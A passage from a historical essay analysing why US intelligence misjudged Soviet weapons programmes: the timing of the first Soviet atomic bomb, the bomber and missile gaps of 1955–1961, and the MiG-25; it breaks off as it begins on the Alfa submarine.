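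The 1946 estimate may have been right, because it referred to a bomb developed "to the stage of production", which comes later than a first test. In an introduction to declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Burr (2009) writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began to produce them in quantity in 1953.

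The estimate became more precise without new evidence. President Truman received the two dates in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum from the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter. Hillenkoetter wrote that nothing received since December required a change in the argument, and that his analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to make projections from what they knew.

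In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had given for a Soviet bomb. The committee's chairman then read out the date it had given as most probable, and a Republican senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

### The June 1947 calculation

Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, later explained in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* how they had reached their earliest date for a Soviet bomb, quoting their summary report of 1 June 1947. A country that wants a plutonium bomb usually begins with a small pilot reactor to prove it can sustain a chain reaction. It then has to build a much larger reactor to make plutonium, a chemical plant to extract it from the used fuel, and the weapon itself. The analysts believed that the Soviet Union had made too little uranium metal to run anything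 bigger than a very small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. They assumed "in the worst case" that it would progress from there as fast as the United States had, and concluded that January 1950 was "the absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

The quoted passage gives the starting point and the result, and we reconstructed the arithmetic between them. The American pilot reactor first ran on 2 December 1942, and the first American test was on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later. Adding 31 months to 1 June 1947 gives January 1950.

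The analysts did not know that the first Soviet reactor had already been running in Moscow for five months, since Christmas Day 1946.

| | Pilot reactor running | First test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 31½ months |
| Soviet Union, as the analysts assumed | 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | 31 months |
| Soviet Union, as it happened | 25 December 1946 | 29 August 1949 | 32 months |

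With the right starting date, the same method would have given 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The estimates of 1948 and 1949 seem to rest on similar arithmetic. According to Lowenhaupt, the crucial assumption behind their earliest date was that the first Soviet pilot reactor had started in the middle or later part of 1947. Adding the American interval to that gives a date between February and August 1950.

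This complicates Steury's explanation that American experience did not offer a valid timeline because it left out what the Soviet Union gained from spies, published information, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. Those advantages did help, but the Soviet Union also had poorer ore and a country to rebuild after the German invasion, and the advantages and handicaps roughly cancelled out between the pilot reactor and the bomb. One match could easily be luck, so it is no reason to trust a home timetable in general. But it does show that the earliest date was wrong because the analysts had put the Soviet Union at the wrong point on the timetable, not because they assumed the timetable would be the same.

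The analysts had a clue that the Soviets had a working reactor. Bitterfeld, a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making calcium for the Soviet atomic programme. In November 1946 it received purity requirements worked out from theory, and in February 1947 it received much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that the Soviet scientists had learned the real requirements from their new reactor. At the time, the analysts thought the revised figures came from a partial mock-up, too small to sustain a chain reaction.

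### Uranium ore and the Bitterfeld calcium

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war, so they tried to measure the programme's inputs instead. Uranium ore seemed the best input to measure because every route to a bomb required it, and the analysts thought prewar geological surveys showed how much the Soviet Union had.

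The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, and joined Britain in buying up supplies elsewhere. Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent uranium. Analysts concluded that the shortage would limit the Soviet programme, and thought it cancelled out any Soviet gains from German scientists or spying.

Evidence against this bottleneck assumption arrived almost at once. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the Bitterfeld works told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. By mid-January 1947 the Americans had confirmed that the Soviet Union required 30 tons a month, and that the calcium had to be distilled to make it pure enough. Steury describes the 30 tons as shipments, but Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, calls it a requirement. Shortages of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant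 steel were holding up the plant that summer.

The order was still extraordinary. American companies made three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. (Steury gives this as total American output, but the largest producer was also selling calcium to the atomic programme.) German industry had used about five tons a month of less pure calcium to clear traces of gas from radio valves, and more in alloys for railway bearings. None of these uses needed distilled calcium.

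Uranium metal for a reactor had to be made with calcium that was almost free of boron. Calcium strips the fluorine from uranium fluoride to leave the metal, but even minute amounts of boron pass from the calcium into the uranium, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Each atom of uranium needs two of calcium, so 30 tons of calcium could in theory produce nearly 90 tons of uranium, but analysts estimated about 60. In July 1947 a source at Bitterfeld supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was making uranium metal.

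The June 1947 report took the calcium seriously. It said the calcium appeared to be meant for two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. It then compared this with its figures for Soviet ore: 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, that would have lasted less than four years. The report judged that Soviet ore could not support a project of this size, and that the programme was going badly.

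The analysts in Washington could equally have concluded that their ore figures were too low. They were relying on old surveys, while the Soviet officials who ordered the calcium knew what ore they had. The analysts had some reason to trust the surveys, because Soviet planners might have ordered the calcium in the hope of finding more uranium, and a former director of the Joachimsthal mines in Czechoslovakia was known to be prospecting for them near Tashkent. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

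The two sets of figures conflicted until the test. In mid-1949 the Soviet stock of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the estimated ore supply was enough for only 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts resolved the discrepancy by assuming one large reactor instead of two. Soviet reactors reached a total of perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s, well above even the 500 implied by the calcium figures in 1947.

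Lowenhaupt blamed hubris, writing that nobody had considered that the Soviet planners might have full engineering information, or that the ore estimates might be low. Steury adds that most of the analysts came from science, where they relied on hard data, and may have been unused to reports from secret sources. That would explain why they preferred a geological survey to an informer. But by the middle of 1947 the calcium evidence included shipping documents, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

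### How 1950 became 1953

A country's ore supply limits how many bombs it can make much more than how soon it can make the first. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The analysts expected Soviet reactors to yield 200 to 400 grams from each ton of uranium, so a first bomb would use up between 15 and 30 tons. A reactor has to hold much more than that, but the analysts allowed only 200 tons to fill two large ones. The 514 tons of oxide they already credited to the Soviet Union in 1947 contained more than 400 tons of uranium.

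In July 1948 the CIA decided that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves, and raised its forecast of Soviet bombs to at most 20 by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if the first came in 1950. The earliest date for the first bomb had also moved, from 1951 in the December 1947 report to mid-1950, but the CIA linked the extra uranium only to the number of bombs.

The analysts' most probable date, 1953, was three years later than their earliest, 1950, because of how they made their estimates. Their section had inherited from army engineers the habit of finding the minimum time a job would take and then estimating how far it was likely to slip. They based the minimum on the American pace, then assumed for the most probable date that the Soviet Union would be much slower. Mirror-imaging therefore explains less of the 1953 date than one might expect, since analysts who assumed that Soviet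 engineers would do as well as American ones would have said 1950.

Analysts had several reasons to expect delay. Hillenkoetter reported in 1948 that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, although this did not show what progress that authority had expected. The ore shortage made the whole programme look weak. Analysts also thought that an export ban was keeping equipment from Soviet plants, and Steury thinks this belief probably explains why they moved their estimated date for the first bomb towards 1953.

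Steury dates the export restrictions to April 1946 and attributes them to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their controls, but Western governments did not set up COCOM until late 1949. The date does fit a narrower measure, as Lowenhaupt recalls that "we in the U.S." put vacuum pumps on a control list that month, which stopped an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. He calls it the "COCOM" list, in quotation marks. In 1947 the American army command in Germany also stopped shipments of pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone.

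Some goods got past these controls. Lowenhaupt's earlier article, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, describes a group of Soviet buyers who acquired about three million dollars' worth of goods in the United States, apparently for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste. Lowenhaupt could not tell whether the controls had slowed the Soviet programme at all, but he was sure they had forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of its own equipment.

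By 1949 the analysts had found another possible bottleneck, the material used to slow neutrons in a natural-uranium reactor. This was usually heavy water or very pure graphite. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department, commenting on the estimate of 1 July 1949, reported definite proof that the Soviet Union had a large heavy-water programme, but not even low-grade rumours that it had suitable graphite. If it used only heavy water, it could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson did not rule out a graphite reactor, and the official earliest date for a Soviet bomb stayed at mid-1950.

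The Soviet Union had in fact chosen graphite. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of its programme, told Stalin in 1946 that this was for expediency, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The analysts could have inferred the choice from the purity of the calcium. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities than graphite ones, so a programme that planned only heavy-water reactors would not have needed calcium so pure. Lowenhaupt thought they missed this because the United States used its purest uranium in both kinds of reactor, and they assumed the Russians might do the same.

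The same habit had already wasted the analysts' time over the calcium. American plants usually made uranium metal with magnesium, which was cheaper, so the analysts investigated at length whether the Russians would switch to it. Lowenhaupt called this a "red herring of our own devising".

The most alarming evidence of 1949 suggested that the Soviet Union had finished a plant designed to extract plutonium. Arneson pointed out that the plant might be idle, because the United States had built one during the war before it had anything to extract. He also told his superiors that the estimates prioritized safety, and so assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Anyone who read his comments that summer would have taken mid-1950 as a deliberately early date for the first Soviet bomb.

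### Spies, German scientists and published secrets

Spying is the best-known explanation for the early Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, writes that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

If that is right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies. Spying could then explain all of the error in the CIA's earliest date, but at most about half of the error in its most probable date. In July 1948 the British Joint Intelligence Committee, which also relied mainly on uranium supplies, had forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. That would have been a good estimate for a programme without spies.

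Steury found that American analysts did not believe the Soviet Union had benefited from its penetration of the Manhattan Project, and that they still held this view in July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest. Some evidence of how far the secrets had spread emerged only after 1955, when German scientists returned from the Soviet Union. The Americans who questioned them found their theory of separating uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion strangely easy to follow, because its symbols and formulae came from Fuchs's wartime papers.

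Spies were most useful for the design of the weapon. Fallout from the test showed that the bomb had a plutonium core surrounded by a layer of uranium. Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, puts its yield at about 22 kilotons and thinks it may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Copying a design that had already worked spared Soviet scientists many experiments and much of the risk of a failed test. They still had to build a production reactor near Kyshtym in the Urals, run it long enough to make the plutonium, and extract it. If that work took longer than the design, a stolen design alone would have brought the test forward very little, and information about reactors and chemical extraction would have mattered more.

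According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a study of papers published in 1939 and 1940 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any other country's. Leningrad had the first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, on the European continent. In April 1940 the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee, about half a year after Roosevelt set up the American one.

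In 1945 the United States published the official Smyth report, which described how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. Hiroshima had already proved that a bomb would work. Steury fairly calls that certainty an "incalculable advantage", and nobody can say how many months it saved the Soviet programme.

German scientists helped the Soviet bomb project less than Steury suggests. He writes that Werner Heisenberg "had been on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, and that analysts should have seen from this how much expertise the Soviet Union had acquired. In the passage Steury cites, Lowenhaupt says only that the German scientists were just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Heisenberg was close to a working reactor but still far from building a bomb.

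Some Germans contributed to the Soviet bomb. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal in wartime Germany, ran the German team at Elektrostal and received a Stalin Prize after the test. The German groups at Sukhumi worked mostly on separating isotopes, which a plutonium bomb did not need, and the search for ore near Tashkent reportedly failed.

### Organisation and priority

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, puts much of the blame for the poor estimates on how the United States ran its intelligence. The government dismantled much of its wartime atomic intelligence organisation and rebuilt it without urgency, because officials assumed they had years to spare. Several agencies collected information piecemeal, and analysts scattered across the government relied on American and German experience. Their estimates persuaded policymakers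 that there was no immediate threat, which removed the pressure to improve the estimates.

The CIA's output reflected the low priority given to atomic intelligence. Steury counted about 80 estimates from the Office of Reports and Estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to atomic energy. The office was occupied with the Berlin blockade, a possible communist election victory in Italy and whether Stalin meant to attack the West, a question it answered well. It was so detached from the atomic work that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, it issued a paper still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

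Poor organisation does not explain the central mistake, however, because the same small group had both the calcium figures and the ore figures, and believed the ore figures. Burr writes that the office failed to consider the calcium reports, but the specialists who wrote the atomic estimates had collected and used them. Lowenhaupt says that in 1948 and 1949 new findings about Bitterfeld went into the estimates as fast as his section could compile them. British and American officers were confident enough about the calcium to plan to sabotage it with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons.

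A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He was referring to the estimates of Soviet ore, which rested entirely on geological reasoning. More collectors might have found the mines in the Urals or the Moscow reactor, but Soviet security was very tight.

The Americans learned of the test because some officials had wanted a check that did not depend on the estimates. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in April 1947 that monitoring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover a foreign test (quoted in *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Invention & Technology). Early findings about the German scientists in the Soviet Union encouraged the Air Force to start watching for a test two years before it expected one. An interim detection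 network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska brought back filters carrying radioactive debris. It was the network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

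## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came earlier than American analysts had expected. Over the next dozen years, they twice overestimated Soviet progress. They forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, and later hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but it took much longer to build anything like those numbers. The public came to know these supposed Soviet leads as the bomber gap and the missile gap.

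The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA prepared with the intelligence branches of the armed services, the State Department and others. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote, so the declassified texts show which agencies held which views.

### From a flypast to 800 bombers

According to the CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the bomber scare began with an air display in Moscow in 1955. The Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Because no air force can fly all its aircraft at once, analysts assumed that there might be forty. The Bear, a heavy bomber with turboprop engines, also made its first public appearance that July.

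A flypast might explain an estimate of forty aircraft, but not the agencies' March 1956 forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The agencies explained in a foreword that their evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to be able to strike American nuclear forces and, for the next few years, would have to do so mainly with aircraft, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies described the result as a force the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire".

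The next year they raised the forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. They still counted only 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service, the same numbers as in January 1956. Army intelligence objected that the Soviet Union was making two or three Bisons a month and would need more than ten a month to reach 500. Adding three a month to the existing 40 would give about 175 by mid-1960. The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500.

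Photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, helped settle how many bombers the Soviet Union was building. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, credits detailed CIA work on Soviet aircraft factories, based on the photographs and other technical intelligence. By 1958 analysts were fairly sure that only one factory made Bison bombers. Its output had peaked at three or four a month in the summer of 1957, and it had almost stopped production after making about 85 in all.

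| Estimate | Forecast for | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 |
| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 700 |
| 1957 | mid-1960 | 800 |
| 1958 | mid-1960 | 100–200, including tankers |
| Largest force the Soviet Union ever had | | 150, plus 50 tankers |

The 1954 forecast, made before the flypast, was much better than the two that followed it. In 1958 the agencies distinguished more carefully between Moscow's capabilities and its likely actions, writing that it could have five or six hundred heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1963 but that two or three hundred was more likely. Even the lower estimate was a little high, because the Soviet leadership was unhappy with the Bison and had decided to concentrate on missiles.

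### The missile estimates

In March 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they thought it could have one ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October. In December the agencies issued a special estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They now expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

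From early 1960 the agencies forecast launchers as well as missiles, because a missile without a launcher cannot be fired in a first salvo. The table shows how many operational ICBM launchers they expected. The actual numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history.

| Estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
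| | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | little change | 75–125 |
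| | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual | | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, also gave 35 launchers for mid-1960, when the Soviet Union had four. The Army and Navy expected numbers near the bottom of the range for mid-1961, while the State Department, the Air Force and the Joint Staff expected numbers near the top.

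By August the agencies could no longer agree on a range. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, published by the State Department, they described three possible Soviet programmes and each picked one. The State Department and the Joint Staff took positions between those of the CIA and the Air Force. The published text omits the chart of yearly figures, but the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the figures for mid-1961.

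In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to 10 to 25 launchers. They correctly forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The Air Force dissented again, and its forecast for that date was nearly three times the actual number.

### From "could build" to "will build"

In December 1957 the agencies had very little evidence about the Soviet ICBM programme. They knew of four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Central Asia, two of which had carried satellites. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought that the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that ICBM testing had not properly begun. The agencies did not know which factories, if any, were working on the missile.

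The agencies assumed that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial ICBM force as fast as it could, because being first would bring military, political and psychological advantages. They defined "substantial" as 500 missiles, a figure they called arbitrary, and worked out what such a force would take. Factories would have to reach about 40 missiles a month within 10 to 14 months of starting series production, and make more than 700 in all, because some would be used for tests and training. Fifty launch sites and their equipment would cost the equivalent of 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars, depending on how well they could survive a nuclear attack. The agencies judged that the Soviet economy could afford the programme.

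All this showed only that 500 missiles were feasible. The agencies admitted that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build that many, and they wrote that the missiles "could probably be produced" on their timetable. But they had also written that Moscow would go as fast as it could, so the two statements together implied that the Soviet Union would probably have 500 missiles on that timetable.

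In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, and explained that the intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do, not just what they could do. His predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senators suspected that someone had changed the method to get a more reassuring estimate. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, replied that the agencies also had better evidence.

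The new measure still gave a figure 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. The agencies had no direct evidence of Soviet intentions, so they calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to knock out American bomber bases and other nuclear forces. They assumed that Moscow wanted enough missiles for deterrence and for a pre-emptive attack. The main limit was then how quickly Soviet industry could build missiles and launch sites. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the range came from the output of one factory and the high end from two. By August 1960 the agencies had conceded that their calculations of Soviet needs varied too much to be reliable.

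The factory figures were hypothetical too. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) assumed that one large plant, which the agencies had been unable to identify, had started in early 1959 and taken 18 months to reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month. A steady climb would yield about 90 to 135 missiles, and a further year at the peak would add 120 to 180, which roughly matches the paper's figure of 200 to 300 missiles for mid-1961.

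American experience also provided the best argument against a large Soviet force. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and concluded that a 500-missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Such an effort should have been visible. In the spring of 1960 an interagency working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam.

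The analysts disagreed about how much weight to give this lack of evidence. The Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the missile sites, which was possible because U-2 aircraft had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. The Army replied in a footnote in August 1960 that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

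The agencies also disagreed about the pace of testing. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort, and the agencies adopted that view. According to Garthoff, the Air Force took a long pause in the tests to mean that the missile had no problems and was already going into service, while the CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought that it had problems.

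### Why the Soviet Union built only four launchers

The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, flew reliably and remained the main Soviet space booster, but it was a very awkward weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and was roughly twice as bulky as the American Atlas. Its very cold propellants could not stay in the missile for long, so each missile needed on-site storage for at least five large railway tank cars of propellant. It also needed an assembly building, heavy lifting equipment and a ground guidance station, and it could probably travel long distances only by rail. The first two launch pads at Tyuratam each took about two years to build.

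The agencies had agreed on most of these facts by the spring of 1961, some of them well before. They still expected a large SS-6 force because the Soviet Union kept testing the missile. Parkinson and Potter call these tests the strongest evidence then available. By September the agencies had concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few SS-6s and press on with a better missile, the SS-7, which was smaller, used storable propellants and needed far less equipment. The first operational SS-6 launchers were ready only in mid-1960, and there were never more than four.

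In 1960 the United States had 18 operational Atlas missiles, its first-generation ICBM, so any ICBM gap that year was in America's favour.

### U-2 flights, Corona and Penkovsky

U-2 photographs were sharp enough to show activity at a factory or launch site, but each flight covered only a strip of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights. His targets included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter think his photographs would have identified launchers at both sites and called into question the assumption that the SS-6 was the missile to worry about.

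Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The pictures were less detailed than the U-2's but covered far more ground. The first batch showed nothing useful about ICBMs. A second mission in December photographed an ICBM site, and analysts identified two launch complexes in photographs from June and July 1961.

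By September the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts now knew what to look for, because launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test ranges. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected, and had found none in many of the places they had suspected. They accepted that the uncovered areas might also contain complexes, and chose 25 as their upper figure partly to allow for any they had missed.

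The photographs did not reveal Soviet plans, and in the same estimate the agencies still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. But analysts could now set a limit on how fast the Soviet Union could build them. To build 100 or more launchers a year from 1963, it would have to start a major construction programme within a year, and analysts expected to be able to see that programme if it began.

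In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing about ICBMs to make Western leaders plan against a force that hardly existed. He said the Soviet Union might have tens of them, counting those in testing, but not hundreds, and warned that this would change in two or three years. His word could not settle the matter, because a single agent may be wrong or planted. But it led analysts to re-examine their own evidence, and Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, admitted that this evidence "really hadn't been much".

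Analysts also learned from an accident. In October 1960 an unusual number of aircraft flew to Tyuratam, testing stopped for three months, and Moscow announced that the head of its missile forces had died in an air crash. Analysts later worked out that a new missile had exploded on the test range, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the missile was the SS-7 and was far from ready.

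### Why the estimates were so high

Mirror-imaging explains part of both errors. Analysts expected Soviet bombers to develop in the same order as American ones, from a copy of the B-29 to equivalents of the B-36 and B-52. They also assumed that Moscow's priority was to reach the United States, but the Soviet Union put more effort into weapons for a war in Europe and Asia. Garthoff notes that from 1954 to 1957 the agencies underestimated its medium bombers while overestimating its heavy ones. In September 1961, when the Soviet Union had at most 25 ICBM launchers, the agencies credited it with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. They conceded that Moscow wanted more of these than they had supposed.

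Mirror-imaging fits the Air Force's position less well, because its intelligence chief assumed that Soviet leaders were more aggressive than Americans. The estimators thought those leaders would settle for deterrence, but he argued that they wanted "decisive military superiority".

The armed services also had an interest in the estimates. The Air Force had bombers and missiles to pay for, and its figures were the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services. Those interests would explain why the forecasts differed much better than why they were all too high. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, expected 150 launchers in mid-1961, and the Army and Navy expected 50, but there were four. A service with an interest could still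 have a good argument, as the Army did when it counted Bisons.

Soviet boasting misled American intelligence in 1959. Khrushchev announced in February that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. In November he said that a single factory had made 250 missiles in a year. But in December 1957, before these boasts, the agencies had already forecast 500 missiles. The Soviet claim they had at that point, the announcement of the August 1957 test, was true.

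Sputnik probably mattered more than the 1949 surprise. Within nine months of the launch, the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs about two years earlier than before, and Garthoff describes their reaction as somewhat panicked. The influence of the earlier surprise is harder to trace, but it fits his account of agencies that leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

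These pressures would have had little effect if the agencies had known more. The agencies shared an assumption about what Moscow wanted and had almost no evidence that could contradict it, so each could choose the estimate that seemed prudent or useful. Within months of getting wide photographic coverage, all except the Air Force had estimates close to the true number.

### American missiles

The United States spent heavily to guard against a missile gap. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the gap, and in early 1961 his administration sped up production of the Minuteman ICBM and the Polaris submarine missile. It kept to large programmes after the gap had disappeared, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The missile gap was not the only cause, because the Air Force and Navy had started both projects earlier and would have pressed for large forces anyway.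 According to a magazine article by Gresham, the head of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minutemen.

Garthoff thinks American estimators rarely considered how their estimates might affect the threat they were measuring. If a forecast of Soviet missiles led the United States to build more missiles, Moscow might respond by doing the same. Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, then began to grow again. In 1971 it reached 1,450, the number the Air Force had predicted for 1966.

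## Soviet aircraft, submarines and biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

By the late 1960s satellites had made it fairly easy to count Soviet missiles, aircraft and submarines. American analysts still had to infer what these weapons were made of, how well they worked and why Moscow wanted them. In the cases below, sources such as a defecting pilot or the papers of a Soviet official later made it possible to check these inferences.

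### The MiG-25

Prototypes of the MiG-25, a Soviet interceptor that NATO called the Foxbat, set 29 flight records, according to HistoryNet. Photographs showed very large wings, which usually let a fighter turn tightly, so many people in the West feared that the MiG-25 could outrun and outmanoeuvre anything they had. That fear helped shape the American F-15, which first flew in 1972, before any Western engineer had examined a MiG-25.

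Large wings make an aircraft agile only if it is light, and a photograph does not show weight. CIA's *Estimating Aircraft Performance* describes how American specialists worked from a drawing. They measured the exhaust and air intakes and tried to match them to a known engine. They usually found no match and had to estimate the thrust from assumptions. A weight analyst estimated the take-off weight and divided it among fuel, structure, wings and other parts. The weight of the structure depends on the metal. At nearly three times the speed of sound, ordinary aluminium alloys get hot enough to weaken, and American engineers had built their fastest aircraft, the SR-71, mostly of titanium. An analyst who assumed the MiG-25 was also mostly titanium would have greatly underestimated its weight.

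On 6 September 1976 Lieutenant Viktor Belenko landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Specialists who examined the aircraft found that its structure was mainly nickel steel, which, according to National Security Journal, Soviet industry could weld reliably and produce in quantity. The MiG-25 needed its big wings just to carry its own weight. Loaded, it weighed about 37 tonnes and had about 61 square metres of wing, so each square metre had to lift about 600 kilograms, compared with about 360 for an F-15 weighing about 20 tonnes with 56 square metres of wing.

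The radar weighed more than half a ton and used vacuum tubes. It had a range of about 56 miles and could not detect targets flying below about 500 metres, but it was powerful enough to overcome a bomber's jamming. Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* gave the maximum range of Belenko's aircraft as 1,200 miles, against 2,100 for the American F-4. The Soviet designers had wanted it to shoot down the B-70, a supersonic American bomber that never entered service.

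Time called the MiG-25 "a clinker", but people with access to the evidence were less dismissive. At a briefing on 24 September, American officials heard that the examination so far "generally" confirmed earlier American assessments (Ford Library, 1976). In October a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, quoted Japanese and American experts as considering the aircraft a first-class weapon for its single mission of intercepting bombers. The classified estimates therefore seem to have been much more accurate than the public alarm. The aircraft's records were genuine, but alarmists wrongly inferred agility from them.

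### The Alfa submarine

While Soviet designers were using steel for the MiG-25, Soviet shipyards were making a submarine hull out of titanium. In 1969 people walking along the Neva in Leningrad saw a small, streamlined submarine at the Sudomekh shipyard. American naval analysts first took it for a new diesel boat because the yard had built them before. Herb Lord, a senior analyst, soon decided it was nuclear-powered, and NATO named it the Alfa.

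*The ALFA SSN* (Thamm, 1993), an article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the ten-year argument that followed. Thamm took over the case in 1978 and agreed with Lord, so the article is one side's account.

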